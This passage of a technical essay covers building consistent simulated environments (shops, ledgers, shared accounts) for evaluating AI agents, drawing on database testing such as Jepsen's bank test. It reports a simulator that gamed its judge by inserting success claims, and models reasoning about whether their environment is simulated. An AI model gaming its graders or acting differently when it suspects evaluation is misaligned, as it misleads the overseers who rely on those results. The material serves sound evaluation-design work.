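A main agent could consult sub-agents for finance or disputes, and all of them used the same state. However, the main agent called each sub-agent as a tool, one at a time, and a model wrote the sub-agent's answer as it did any other tool result. Khedar and colleagues report no test in which independent agents acted at the same time, and no separate score for the conversations with sub-agents. They also warn that updates to several records may introduce subtle inconsistencies, and they are investigating hybrids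 that use code for structured operations.

### How Gecko and Qwen-AgentWorld handle state

Gecko keeps its state record as a short text. If the record reads "apples in cart: 3" and a tool's output shows that one was removed, a model changes the 3 to a 2. Zhang and colleagues measured the accuracy of these updates only indirectly, by asking a model to judge whether an agent had completed its task and comparing its verdicts with those of a benchmark's official checker. The judge recognised 96.7% of successes when the tools were real and 91.3% when Gecko simulated them. It recognised 87.5% of failures in both cases.

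The simulated results were therefore good enough for most of these judgments, but a task can succeed even when a balance is wrong. Errors also matter less in Gecko than in an evaluation, because Gecko's agent carries out its final plan with real tools, while an evaluation may use the simulated balance as the score.

Gecko's checks on incoming requests show how to divide work between code and a model. Code detected all the tested format errors, such as text where a number should be. A helper model checked for errors of meaning, such as a company's name where the tool requires its stock symbol, and detected 63% to 71% of them. It rejected none of the correct requests.

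*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes models trained on more than 10 million records of real interactions to simulate environments. The models predict each result from the conversation and, if available, a description of the initial state. An agent trained on 4,000 of these simulated environments improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, so a simulator can be useful without being exact. But training helped less when the simulator lacked a sufficiently detailed initial state.

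The Qwen Team graded the simulators by giving a judge both the simulated result and the real one. Identifiers and the results of running code had to match exactly, but the judge was told to allow "reasonable variance" in numbers that change in real time, including counts. This makes sense for counting visitors to a website, but not for counting a shop's stock. If the shop had 12 cans and sold 5, the only correct answer is 7.

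In a second, stricter set of tests, the researchers wrote code to check results that depended on an earlier change to the state, such as a database query after an update. For tool calls, GPT-5.4 passed 88% of these checks and the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model passed 78%. If errors were independent, a model with an 88% success rate would have a 28% chance of getting ten such results right in a row.

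For some of its simulated search tasks, the Qwen Team built databases of 300 to 500 invented facts and used SQL queries to find the correct answers. The model could then write convincing search results about a fictional world while the database determined what was true in it.

### Repairing a simulated result

AISI kept a language model as its simulator and fixed some of the model's weaknesses. It gave the simulator helper tools to compute values such as hashes, regenerated faulty responses, and could roll a run back to an earlier point.

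Each of these repairs has limits when agents share money or stock. A calculator would ensure that 12 − 4 = 8, but if A has already bought 5 cans, B's simulator should have started from 7. Regenerating a response helps only if something detects the fault first. Code can check the length of a hash from the response alone, but it needs a record of A's purchase to check B's stock.

Rollback works well with one agent because the agent's context holds everything it has seen. If the evaluator removes a wrong result and everything after it, the agent continues as if the error had never happened. With several agents, the error can spread before anyone finds it:

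| Time | Event | What a rollback has to undo |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A buys 5 of 12 cans | Nothing, because this was correct |
| 10:01 | B is shown 12 cans instead of 7 | B's context from this point |
| 10:02 | B tells C that 12 remain | C's context from this point |
| 10:03 | C cancels an order with another supplier | The cancellation and its $40 refund |
| 10:04 | D sees the refund in the shared balance | D's context from this point |

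If the evaluator corrects only B's context, C will still have a message from B that is missing from B's own context. To be sure of removing the error, the evaluator has to rewind every agent that saw it, was told about it or read a value it affected, which in a busy shared account soon means every agent.

Researchers can do such a rollback if they have a snapshot of the database and all the agents' contexts, taken at the same moment. But rolling back also discards valid work. If 100 agents each make a call every five seconds, going back one minute loses 1,200 calls. The agents may then make different choices, so the evaluator gets a new run rather than a corrected copy of the old one. Choosing which runs to rewind can also bias the results, for example if researchers rewind only when an agent complains about the numbers. They should decide in advance which errors lead to a rollback and report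 how often it happens.

### Why realistic text can contain a wrong sum

Critique refinement, in which one model criticises the simulated text and another revises it, can also improve a simulator. An evaluator can measure the result with a realism win rate, which is how often a judge finds a simulated transcript more realistic than a real one. At 50%, the judge has no overall preference for the real transcripts.

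Even a rate of 50% would not show that the accounts were correct. In the earlier example, the shared account showed $640 when it should have held $565, and both balances look equally realistic on a bank statement. A judge that reads only one agent's transcript can't find the error, because that transcript may not include the missing $75 purchase. A judge with every transcript could add up all the payments, but code can do this faster and without mistakes.

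An experiment by the Qwen Team also suggests that realism is a poor test for small errors. The team rewarded a simulator when a judge thought its result could have come from a real environment. The simulator barely improved, mainly because the judge's choices became unreliable once the simulated and real results were nearly identical. A judge might miss a wrong digit in a statement for the same reason.

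Training can also raise a simulator's scores from a judge without making the simulator more accurate. During the Qwen Team's training, one simulator began adding claims that an operation had succeeded "with all fields correctly populated", which raised its scores. The team reduced this problem partly by checking some results with code.

Critique refinement could still improve a supplier's emails, where realism is hardest to program, but it must not be able to change the numbers. If a critic flags a price of $2.50 as suspiciously round and the model changes it to $2.47, the email no longer matches the payment.

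### What the model may write in a hybrid

The hybrid prevents such changes by keeping the numbers out of the model's hands. When B buys four cans at $2.50 each and three remain, code first records the purchase in the ledger and produces these facts:

```json
{
  "order_id": "1043",
  "status": "confirmed",
  "product": "cola",
  "quantity": 4,
  "total": "$10.00",
  "stock_remaining": 3,
  "time": "10:05:12"
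}
```

The model receives the facts and writes a message with placeholders, such as "Thanks for your order! We've packed {quantity} cans of {product} for you." Code then replaces the placeholders with the recorded values. Responsibility for each field is fixed in advance:

| Field | Who writes it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prices, quantities and balances | Code | Take them from the committed transaction |
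| Times, order numbers and hashes | Code | Generate or compute them once and save them |
| Whether an order succeeded, and why not | Code | Use a fixed sentence for each outcome |
| Names and product descriptions | A model, once | Save the first version and show it to every agent |
| Greetings, small talk and tone | A model | Use placeholders for any recorded fact |

The database should save names and descriptions as well as numbers, because agents can compare both. If A and B both ask who runs the shop, they should get the same name. If they ask at the same moment, the database should keep whichever answer it saves first and give it to both.

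Before the environment sends a message, code should check it in four steps:

1. **Check the placeholders.** Each one must refer to a fact that this agent is allowed to see.
2. **Look for other quantities.** Reject digits outside the placeholders, as well as words such as "dozen", "half", "both" and "tomorrow". Product names also need placeholders, since some contain digits.
3. **Fill in the values.** Use the saved results of the transaction, without reading the stock again.
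4. **Compare the finished message with the record.** Its amounts and status must match the ledger, and it must not offer a refund, discount or delivery that the record does not contain.

Code can't complete the last step alone, because a sentence such as "I'm afraid we've just sold out" can contradict a confirmed order without containing any digits. A second model can look for such contradictions, although EnvSimBench shows that models sometimes miss facts that are plainly stated in a record. For important messages, it is safer to let the model write only a greeting and a closing line.

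If a message fails the check, the environment requests another draft, and after two failures it sends a plain template. In either case, the environment must not repeat the purchase. The purchase has already committed, so a new draft can change only the wording. In a simulator where the model writes the whole response, regenerating it to fix a clumsy sentence could also change the balance.

A model's interpretation of an agent's messages also needs checking. In Vending-Bench, for example, the agent orders stock by email. A model can turn "I'll take 60 cans if you can do $1.80" into a proposed order, and code can then check that the supplier would accept that price and has enough stock, and that the agent has enough money. These checks could miss the model misreading 60 as 16, because the ledger would still balance. The supplier should therefore repeat the quantity and price and wait for the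 agent to confirm before charging it.

The single writer continues to the next call while a model writes the message, so A may see that only three cans remain while B is still waiting for its receipt. The stock count A sees is still consistent with B's receipt, because the receipt gives 10:05:12 as the time of purchase. For calls that need no prose, such as a balance check, the environment can skip the model and return the numbers directly.

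## Testing whether the totals hold

Code that keeps the accounts still needs testing, even if no language model handles the numbers. Ordinary tests make one call at a time, so they never trigger race conditions. Database engineers use the bank test, which is designed to catch them.

### The bank test

The test has four steps. The amounts here come from PingCAP, the company that makes the SQL database TiDB:

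1. **Open the accounts.** Five accounts hold $10 each, so the total is $50.
2. **Move money at random.** Several clients transfer random amounts between random pairs of accounts at the same time. One might move $5 from account 1 to account 2.
3. **Keep reading.** Meanwhile, other clients repeatedly read all five balances.
4. **Check every reading.** Each one must add up to $50, including those taken while transfers were under way.

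Each reading of the total has to come from a single transaction. Otherwise, read skew could produce a wrong total even in an environment with no bugs. Agents rarely have a tool that shows every account, so the environment's author needs to add one for the test.

The rest of the test takes little code. cljdoc's *lite.workload.bank* documents a version with three operations: open the accounts, make a transfer and read all the balances. The same test works for inventory if shelves and warehouses replace the accounts and cans replace the dollars.

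Accounts that open and close during a run need testing too. Yugabyte's *Jepsen testing* describes a daily test of the company's database in which some transactions create an account with money from another, or delete an account and transfer its balance. The total of all balances must stay the same throughout.

### How Dgraph gained $2

Jepsen, the group that tests databases, ran the bank test on Dgraph, which stores data as a network of linked records. Dgraph sometimes moves blocks of data between servers to balance the load, and Jepsen triggered such moves during the test. The accounts held $100 in total. In one run, a client transferred $2 from account 6 to account 3:

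| Account | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | $51 | $1 | $5 | $11 | $3 | $8 | $21 | $100 |
| Correct result | $51 | $1 | $7 | $11 | $3 | $6 | $21 | $100 |
| What Dgraph returned | $51 | $1 | $7 | $11 | $3 | $8 | $21 | $102 |

Account 3 gained $2 but account 6 lost nothing, and the extra money stayed for the rest of the run. In another run, the total fell permanently to $98. A reading had combined one account's balance from after a transfer with another's from before it. Such an error is temporary unless a transfer uses the reading to calculate new balances, which makes the loss or gain permanent.

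The direction of an error can help identify its cause. Dgraph had a second fault that made balances briefly disappear during a move. Kyle Kingsbury (aphyr), who runs Jepsen, pointed out in *Read skew leading to logical data corruption with tablet moves* that this fault could only have lowered the total, so something else must have raised it to $102.

The fault was hard to reproduce. A Dgraph engineer ran the test ten times on a newer build, ten minutes each time, and every run passed. Kingsbury then found the fault in a slightly later build. Jepsen's report listed it as unresolved, although it had not yet appeared in the newest build.

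### What a constant total misses

A double charge or a wrong recipient leaves the total unchanged, as in the earlier shop example, and so do several other errors. Each row below starts again from five accounts of $10:

| What happens | Balances afterwards | Check that finds the error |
|---|---|---|
| $5 moves from account 1 to account 2 | 5, 15, 10, 10, 10 | None needed, because this is correct |
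| The $5 goes to account 3 instead | 5, 10, 15, 10, 10 | Compare each transfer with the request |
| The payment takes effect twice | 0, 20, 10, 10, 10 | Count the transfers for each request |
| Account 1 pays $12 to account 2 | −2, 22, 10, 10, 10 | Check the limit after every transfer |
| Two $5 payments arrive as $6 and $4 | 5, 16, 5, 14, 10 | Recompute each balance from the ledger |
| A client sees the old balances after the payment | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | Check the order of operations |

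In the fifth row, the ledger records two payments of $5, one from account 1 to account 2 and one from account 3 to account 4. The recomputed balances are therefore 5, 15, 5, 15 and 10. Two of them differ from the stored balances, even though the totals match.

Recomputing would not find the errors in the second and third rows if the ledger contained the wrong recipient or the duplicate payment. The checks on the town economy had the same weakness. The test clients therefore need to keep a separate list of their requests and the replies they received.

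The standard bank test already covers the fourth row. According to Jepsen's documentation on cljdoc, the balances must all be non-negative and add up to the total. If a simulation allows overdrafts, the test should compare each balance with that account's own limit instead of zero.

Quotas need a different check because a timeout can leave the client unsure whether its request counted. Jepsen has a test for counters that only go up, in which every reading must lie within a range:

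confirmed use ≤ displayed use ≤ attempted use

If the service has confirmed 40 requests and three more have timed out, the displayed usage can be anywhere from 40 to 43. For a token bucket, the test should apply this range to the total tokens spent, because the number remaining also rises as the bucket refills.

### Checking the order of operations

The last row of the table is harder to check because every balance in it was correct at some point. *Elle* (Kingsbury and Alvaro, 2020) describes a tool that works out which transactions must have come before others and then looks for contradictions.

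Elle works best with lists. If a balance rises from $10 to $15, nobody can tell which of two $5 payments caused it, but an account statement that lists payments by number shows which ones have arrived and in what order. A double-entry ledger already records this kind of data.

In one test of TiDB, a list began as [2, 1]. In terms of payments, this is what happened:

1. A read the statement as [2, 1] and added payment 4.
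2. B added payment 5.
3. C read the statement as [2, 1, 5, 4].

A did not see payment 5, so A's transaction must have come before B's. But C's reading lists payment 4 after payment 5, so A's transaction must also have come after B's. No order satisfies both, so the transactions were not properly isolated. The cause was TiDB's automatic retry feature, which wrote a transaction's changes again after a conflict, regardless of what had changed in the meantime. An environment that retries its agents' payments this way would have the same bug.

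Kingsbury and Alvaro found faults in all four databases they tested, and almost all of the faults were previously unknown. PingCAP had reported that TiDB, one of the four, passed the bank test. PingCAP may have tested a different version, so this does not prove that the bank test missed the faults.

Elle can also test for strict serializability if it is given each call's start and finish times. This would detect an agent reading an old balance after another agent had received a receipt. But Elle does not check amounts, so it would miss an environment that overcharged every buyer by 10% while keeping the order of operations consistent.

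### Scripted clients in place of models

Scripts can run all of these tests without a language model, making the same tool calls thousands of times faster and at almost no cost. The scripted calls should go through the same software as the agents' calls, including any automatic retries, because errors can arise there too.

The scripts should concentrate on tools that share state. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* looked for agents acting on values that another agent had since changed. It found this in 90 of 100 sessions with a shared workspace and in none of the 500 sessions where the tools shared no state. The tests used one model and one framework, so the 90% rate may not apply elsewhere.

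Even a few clients can interleave in many ways. Suppose two payments on the same account each read the balance and then write a new one. The four steps can happen in six orders, and four of those lose an update. With three clients that take five steps each, there are 756,756 orders. A test can try every order in a small case but has to sample orders at random in a larger one.

*S-Bus* checks all 20,763,484 states of a simplified model with three agents, and also reports tests in which none of 884,110 saved changes was corrupted.

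The tests should also include faults, timed to cause as much trouble as possible:

| Fault | When to inject it | What should be true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Between a balance check and the payment | The payment used the current balance |
| Timeout | After the payment commits, before the reply | A retry with the same key adds no transfer |
| Duplicate request | While the first is still running | The ledger contains one transfer |
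| Crash | Between moving the money and moving the goods | Both moved or neither did |
| Late confirmation | Just as the reservation expires | The reservation ended in only one way |

A test can also pass because hardly anything happened. If the environment rejected every payment, the total would never change. Yugabyte therefore fails any run with no reads or no writes. A test author can go further and require, for example, that at least half of the payments succeed and that several hundred fail for lack of money.

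### Comparing every displayed number with the ledger

The bank test reads balances through a special tool, but agents see them in receipts, statements and error messages. To check those, the environment should save the number of the last ledger entry that each reply used. The agent doesn't need to see this number. After the run, a program recomputes the balance at that entry and compares it with the text that the agent received. The entry must also be recent enough:

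last entry when the call began ≤ entry used ≤ last entry when the reply was sent

Suppose that B checks the shared balance. Entry 41 is the latest when the call begins, and entry 42 commits before the reply is sent. The correct balances after entries 40, 41 and 42 are $130, $100 and $80:

| Balance shown to B | Result |
|---|---|
| $80 | Correct after entry 42 |
| $100 | Correct after entry 41 |
| $130 | Already out of date when the call began |
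| $115 | Wrong at every point |

The program should check available balances against the record of holds in the same way. If the author has deliberately delayed a display, such as a storage dashboard that updates hourly, the program should compare it with the ledger as of the time shown on the display.

### What Jepsen found in TigerBeetle

Even a database built for double entry can return wrong results. Kingsbury tested TigerBeetle versions 0.16.11 to 0.16.30 in the report that TigerBeetle paid for. Checking that the total stayed constant was not enough, because he also wanted to test queries, held amounts and error codes. So he wrote a second, much simpler version of the database, which processed one request at a time but still took more than 1,600 lines of code. After each test, he ran all the requests through it in order and compared every reply with TigerBeetle's.

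| Finding | Status |
|---|---|
| Queries with several filters left out matching records | Fixed in 0.16.17 |
| A debugging feature returned wrong timestamps | Fixed in 0.16.14 |
| Seven crashes, two in client software and five in servers | Six fixed by 0.16.29, and one documented |
| Long delays when one server failed | Improved in 0.16.30 and again in 0.16.43 |
| No safe way to replace a server that had lost its data | Recovery command added in 0.16.43 |
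| Clients retried requests forever | Unresolved when the report appeared |

Only the first two were errors in the data TigerBeetle returned. From version 0.16.26 on, Kingsbury's results were consistent with strict serializability, even when he crashed servers, cut network connections and corrupted files.

The missing query results would have mattered most in a simulation. One query returned only one of the nine transfers it should have. An agent that asked for a filtered statement could have found eight payments missing even though the balance was correct. A bank test would still have passed, because no money had appeared or disappeared.

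TigerBeetle already had four programs that tested queries with random data, but all of them missed this bug. Two never combined filters. TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) explains that the other two generated data that was too regular. The records matching each query were always adjacent, so the faulty code, which skips records that don't match, had none to skip. Once the developers made the records and queries more random and checked the exact results, testing reproduced the bug easily.

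Scripts for a simulated shop could have the same problem. If every script buys one product at a time and pays immediately, the tests will never reach a bug in mixed orders or expired reservations. Varying the products, quantities and order of steps makes the tests less likely to miss such bugs.

### Replaying a failing run from its seed

A race condition that appears once in a thousand runs is hard to fix if nobody can reproduce it. Deterministic simulation testing solves this by controlling everything that could differ between two runs. FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* describes how a single-threaded program can simulate a whole cluster of database servers and repeat any run exactly.

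For an environment with scripted clients, it works like this:

1. The test starts with a seed, a number that determines every later random choice.
2. A scheduler lists the steps that could happen next, such as A's payment, B's balance check or the expiry of a reservation.
3. It uses the seeded random numbers to choose one, and decides in the same way whether to add a delay or a crash.
4. It moves the simulated clock forward, carries out the step and checks the rules.

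If seed 4127 produces a balance of $102, running it again produces the same balance at the same step. The developer can add logging, fix the bug and rerun the seed to test the fix. The clock doesn't have to run in real time, so a test of 15-minute reservations can finish in a fraction of a second. According to TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026), its simulator covers in minutes what would take months in normal use.

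All of this works only if the code never reads the computer's real clock or uses an outside source of random numbers. pkg.go.dev's *dst* (2026) documents a small package that provides a replaceable clock and random number source, along with places to inject faults. An ordinary SQL database is harder to control because it orders overlapping transactions itself. This causes little difficulty with a single writer, since the scheduler sets the order of the calls.

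TigerBeetle's developers use their simulator to check safety rules, which forbid something bad, such as money appearing from nowhere, and liveness rules, which require something good to happen eventually. In a simulated shop, every call should eventually get a reply, and every reservation should eventually end. Without liveness rules, an environment that froze halfway through would pass every test of its totals.

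### Recording runs with real models

A seed is not enough to reproduce a run once real models replace the scripts. *Chronicle* (2026) notes that a language model's output may differ between runs even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. The environment therefore has to record what the models did.

*Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out what an exact replay of several agents requires. The code and starting state must be the same. The record must include every model response, tool result and outside input that affected the state, as well as the order in which the agents acted, which researchers could easily forget to save. During the replay, the software should check that each request matches the recorded one before returning the recorded result.

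*Chronicle* replayed each of six recorded failures identically 20 times, without calling a model. But a replay that takes everything from the record runs no new code, so it can't test a fix. *Chronicle* therefore lets developers rerun selected parts of the system and take the rest from the record. To test a repaired ledger, a developer would run it on the agents' recorded calls.

Such a replay shows whether the ledger now returns the right numbers, but not how the agents would have responded to them. If B cancelled an order because it saw $40 instead of $115, the replay will repeat the cancellation even when the ledger returns $115. To find out how B would have reacted to the correct balance, researchers need to run the model again from that point.

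### How many clean runs are enough

A test that finds no failures still leaves some chance that failures occur. If each trial fails with probability p, the probability that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If 3,000 trials all pass, the failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This follows from the rule of three, which estimates the upper limit by dividing three by the number of trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for use with more than 30 patients.

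A short series of passes proves very little by this measure. In 2018, an earlier version of Dgraph passed the bank test in all 16 runs. By the exact formula, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 17%. Dgraph's *How I solved Jepsen with OpenCensus Distributed Tracing* recounts that the developer then left the test to repeat overnight, and the first run failed.

The bound of 0.1% relies on several assumptions:

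- **The trials are independent.** A run with 3,000 payments is one trial, not 3,000, because all the payments share the same starting state and the same sequence of faults.
- **The failure rate stays the same.** If the author changes the code after 2,000 trials, the count starts again from zero.
- **The trials resemble real use.** If the scripts never cancel an order, their results say nothing about cancellations.
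- **The checks detect every failure.** A million clean bank tests would not have found TigerBeetle's missing query results.

A failure rate of 0.1% may also be too high. If one run in 1,000 failed, an evaluation with 1,000 runs would have a 63% chance of at least one failure. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 trials without a failure to establish. If each trial takes one second, 100 machines could finish them in under an hour.

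### Acceptance criteria

More trials don't help if the test is too weak to find the bugs. After thousands of seconds without a failure in Dgraph, Jepsen concluded that its test needed to be more aggressive. An author can measure a test's strength by adding bugs on purpose, for example by removing a lock, ignoring idempotency keys or returning an old balance from a cache. A test that still passes with one of these bugs needs improving before anyone relies on its results.

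An author could accept an environment once it meets these criteria:

| Area | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Money, stock and storage | No unexplained difference in any total or individual balance |
| Limits | No breach at any step, except where the rules allow one |
| Requests | Each confirmed request took effect exactly once, and no request did so twice |
| Displayed numbers | Every number matches a permitted ledger entry |
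| Progress | Every call received a reply, and every reservation ended |
| Coverage | Every tool and every fault occurred at least 100 times |
| Planted bugs | The test found all of them |
| Number of trials | At least 3,000 with no failure since the last change, or more for a large evaluation |

The figures of 100 and 3,000 are only starting points. The requirement for no unexplained differences should not be relaxed, because a one-cent error may come from the same bug as a $100 error. The same checks should run after every real evaluation, since models will make calls that the scripts didn't include.

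### When a violation turns up after a run

Suppose that one of these checks finds a wrong balance in a completed evaluation. The researchers should first keep a copy of all the records and then work through four steps:

1. **Find the first error.** Recompute the balances entry by entry until one differs from what the environment stored or displayed. If every request has an identifier that appears in all the logs, they can follow it from the agent's call to the ledger. Dgraph's developer had spent months on his bank-test failure, and found its cause within a week of adding such identifiers.
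2. **Find who saw it.** List every reply that contained the wrong number or a value calculated from it. Then search the agents' messages, since B may have passed the number on to C.
3. **Find out whether it affected a decision.** Sometimes the records settle this, for example if the environment rejected a $90 payment because it showed $80 instead of $100. Otherwise, researchers can restart the agents from just before the error, several times with the wrong number and several times with the right one, and compare what they do. An agent's own explanation is weaker evidence, because agents do not always mention what influenced them.
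4. **Decide what to do with the run.** The researchers should apply the same rule to every affected run.

The rule could look like this:

| What happened | What to do |
|---|---|
| No agent saw the error, and it didn't affect any other result | Keep the run and correct the score |
| An agent saw it, but its decisions did not depend on it | Keep the run, and report the results with and without it |
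| It changed a decision, or the researchers can't tell | Exclude the run from the main result and repeat it |
| An agent said that the numbers were wrong or the environment was fake | Exclude the run from the main result, and report how often this happened |

As with rollbacks, researchers should write this rule before they see any scores. Even then, exclusion can bias a comparison between models. Races may occur more often with fast models, and careful models may notice more errors, so the excluded runs won't be a random sample. Researchers should report the number of excluded runs for each model next to its score.

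An example shows how much the exclusions could matter. Suppose that agents completed their task in 120 of 200 runs, and that 12 runs, including nine of the successes, contained an accounting error that may have changed a decision. Excluding those 12 runs lowers the success rate from 60% to 59% (111 ÷ 188). With correct accounts, the rate over all 200 runs could have been anywhere from 55.5%, if all 12 had failed, to 61.5%, if all 12 had succeeded. A second model that scored 75% would still be clearly ahead, but whether one that scored 58% ranked above or below the first would depend on the 12 faulty runs.

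## Deciding which real-world discrepancies to reproduce

Those checks count every unexplained difference as a fault in the environment. Real businesses tolerate such differences every day, so an agent might also become suspicious if every number agreed. The risk depends on which numbers the agent can check and how often those numbers are wrong in real systems.

### How often real records are wrong

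*Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (DeHoratius and Raman, 2008) found that 65% of nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one retailer were inaccurate. If every real shop were like these, a count would match the record for only 35% of products, compared with all products in a perfectly consistent simulation. By Bayes' rule, each match would multiply an agent's odds of being in a simulation by 1 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.9, and three matches would multiply them by about 23. An agent that started out 1% confident that it was in a simulation should be 19% confident after three matches.

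This probably overstates the risk. Other shops may keep better records, and accurate records may cluster, since one audit can correct many at once. To detect a discrepancy, the agent also needs a way to count the stock on the shelf. If the environment provides only one stock figure, it can't reproduce a discrepancy because there is nothing to compare that figure with.

The errors also followed patterns. Differences between product categories accounted for 26.4% of the variation in inaccuracy, and differences between stores for only 2.7%. Auditing reduced errors, while a complex store environment made them worse. A simulation would therefore be more realistic if it gave some kinds of product more errors than others and let a stocktake correct them, rather than adding the same random error to every count.

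Software can make records wrong too. Warszawski and Bailis (2017), in *ACIDRain*, looked for races in 12 programs that people use to run online shops, on more than 2 million websites in total. They found 22 vulnerabilities, with at least one in every program except Spree:

| What a race could do | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Leave a wrong stock count | 9 |
| Let customers spend a voucher more than its limit allows | 8 |
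| Let customers receive goods that they had not paid for | 5 |

A stricter isolation level would have prevented only five of the 22. In the other 17 cases, the program had not grouped the related steps into one transaction. Chen, Kwon and Lee's *RACEDB* later found 39 such faults in 14 web applications, 18 of them new.

Warszawski and Bailis attacked their own test installations, so their results show which errors the software allows but not how often they happen in live shops. They note that low traffic usually hides such errors, and for eight of the 22 they slowed the connection to the database by 200 milliseconds. But a user of Magento, one of the programs, had reported a similar problem in a shop, where a product's stock fell to −14 after the shop put it on sale.

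### When two readers disagree about the order

Two agents can also get contradictory readings from a database that has no broken parts. Kingsbury (2025), in *Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL 17.4*, tested a cloud database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. He caused no faults, yet every few minutes some readers saw changes in an order that contradicted what others saw. In a shop that sells five cans of cola and four packets of crisps at almost the same moment, this could happen:

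| Reader | Cola (was 12) | Crisps (was 20) | Sale that appears to come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, using the main copy | 7 | 20 | Cola |
| B, using a read-only copy | 12 | 16 | Crisps |
| Both, a moment later | 7 | 16 | Neither reader can tell |

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells this database. AWS's *Understanding transaction visibility in PostgreSQL clusters with read replicas* explains that ordinary PostgreSQL with read-only copies behaves the same way, and that PostgreSQL's developers have discussed the problem since at least 2013. AWS says the problem loses no data and rarely affects applications.

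Agents would rarely see the error either. One of Kingsbury's tests handled about 1,750 transactions per second, so an error every few minutes is roughly one in several hundred thousand transactions. A whole run of the simulated town in Pokhara involved about 28,000 tool calls. The comparison is rough because the frequency of the error also depends on how closely transactions overlap.

### How players noticed duplicated gold

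Even a commercial system can create money by mistake. In May 2013, a patch to the online game Diablo III raised the largest stack of gold that players could trade in its auction house from 1 million to 10 million. Engadget's *Diablo 3 patch 1.08 has gold duplication bug, Blizzard working on fix* (2013) reported that players then found that cancelling a gold auction refunded twice the amount listed. They could spot the error just by comparing the refund with the listing, much as agents compare a receipt with a balance.

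Game Developer's *Diablo III economy broken by an integer overflow bug* attributes the bug to a number that had grown too large for the space the program reserved for it. Some players broadcast the bug live, and others copied them. They reportedly duplicated trillions in gold and spent some of it on valuable items, which drove up prices, so a player who had never heard of the bug could have noticed its effects.

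Both the fault and the response were public. Blizzard, the game's maker, shut the auction house and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Diablo 3 Auction Houses Down At Least Another 24 Hours*, kept it shut while it audited the transactions. It decided not to roll the game back, partly because honest players would have lost their progress, and instead banned players who had duplicated gold and refunded those who had spent real money on items. A simulated shop that doubled refunds for weeks without anyone closing it, fixing it or apologising would be less realistic than one with no fault.

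### A model that distrusted agreement

There is little evidence that agents find consistent numbers suspicious. The closest case comes from the invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues collected from models' answers about the software maintainer. Mythos 5 observed that GitHub and another source agreed on dates in 2026, and called such a coherent internet "the signature of a high-fidelity emulated/proxied external world". AISI puts the frequency of this argument at 1%, compared with 90% for the most common invalid argument, which was that the maintainer's project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant.

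Even that 1% may have little to do with consistency. Mythos 5 treated 2026 as a future date, so it may have flagged the date itself. The agreement between sources only meant that the same date appeared twice.

AISI replies that a lack of inconsistencies is evidence against simulation. This is right if simulations contradict themselves more often than real systems do, which is likely for most tool results written by a language model. It may be wrong for stock counts in a simulation with an exact ledger, because real shops' stock records are often wrong. A simulation designer therefore has a reason to include errors in some stock records, but little reason to include them in bank balances.

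### Three classes of discrepancy

Whether to reproduce a discrepancy depends on how it would arise in a real system:

| Class | Examples | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary difference with a documented cause | Pending payments, delayed counts, lost or damaged stock | Include it where agents can compare two sources |
| Rare fault of real software | Overselling after a race, a doubled refund, readers that disagree about order | Leave it out, unless the evaluation studies how agents respond to it |
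| Contradiction that no real system would produce | One lamp delivered to two buyers, or a joint account with a permanently different balance for each agent | Remove it |

The last two classes can be hard to tell apart. Shop software can sell one lamp to two customers by mistake, but the shop can't deliver it to both. The environment's author should follow each error through to its consequences. In a real shop, one customer would get the lamp, and the other would get an apology and a refund.

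Ordinary discrepancies are worth including because agents would have to handle them in a real business. An agent that finds three cans missing should check for damage before accusing a colleague of theft. Quotas and storage also have ordinary discrepancies, such as deleted files that still take up space.

The environment can record a cause for every stock difference without showing it to the agents. If a thief takes three cans, the environment moves them in the ledger to a theft account that only the evaluator can see. After the next stocktake, agents see three cans written off as "unexplained loss", as they might in a real shop, where staff don't always find out why stock is missing.

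The reasons to leave out rare software faults are stronger. A race condition that rarely occurs among human shoppers could occur constantly when 100 agents order at once, so copying the faulty code would not reproduce the real failure rate. Copying the code could also distort comparisons between fast and slow models.

Sometimes an evaluator wants to know whether agents would report a doubled refund or exploit it. The environment can then produce the fault deliberately while keeping the ledger balanced. If A cancels a $40 order and receives $80, the ledger records $40 from the shop and $40 from an account called "software faults". The second transfer shows how much A gained from the fault. When the shop discovers the mistake, another transfer takes the $40 back.

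### A record of 50 and a count of 47

Ordinary differences can follow a similar design. The ledger stays exact, and the environment produces each visible difference from a cause that it has recorded:

displayed figure = exact figure + differences that the business has not yet posted

Suppose that a shop opens with 50 cans and an employee drops a crate, damaging three of them. The ledger moves the three cans immediately, but the shop updates its stock record for damage only at the end of the day:

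| Time | Event | On shelf | Damaged | Sold | Stock record | Record minus shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The shop opens | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 10:20 | The crate falls | 47 | 3 | 0 | 50 | 3 |
| 11:00 | A counts the shelf, and B reads the record | 47 | 3 | 0 | 50 | 3 |
| 12:00 | A customer buys five cans | 42 | 3 | 5 | 45 | 3 |
| 17:00 | The shop posts the damage | 42 | 3 | 5 | 42 | 0 |

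In every row, the cans on the shelf, the damaged cans and the sold cans add up to 50. A and B disagree at 11:00, but they can learn about the three damaged cans from a stockroom log entry dated 10:20. The log has to be available from 10:20 because the difference is gone by 17:00. An author who wants to make the cause harder to find could leave out the log and let agents ask the employee or count the cans in the damaged-goods bin. All of these sources must agree on the number and the time.

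If a language model writes the employee's reply, code should supply the facts, as in the hybrid design. Otherwise the model could invent a theft, and the agents would have to account for six missing cans.

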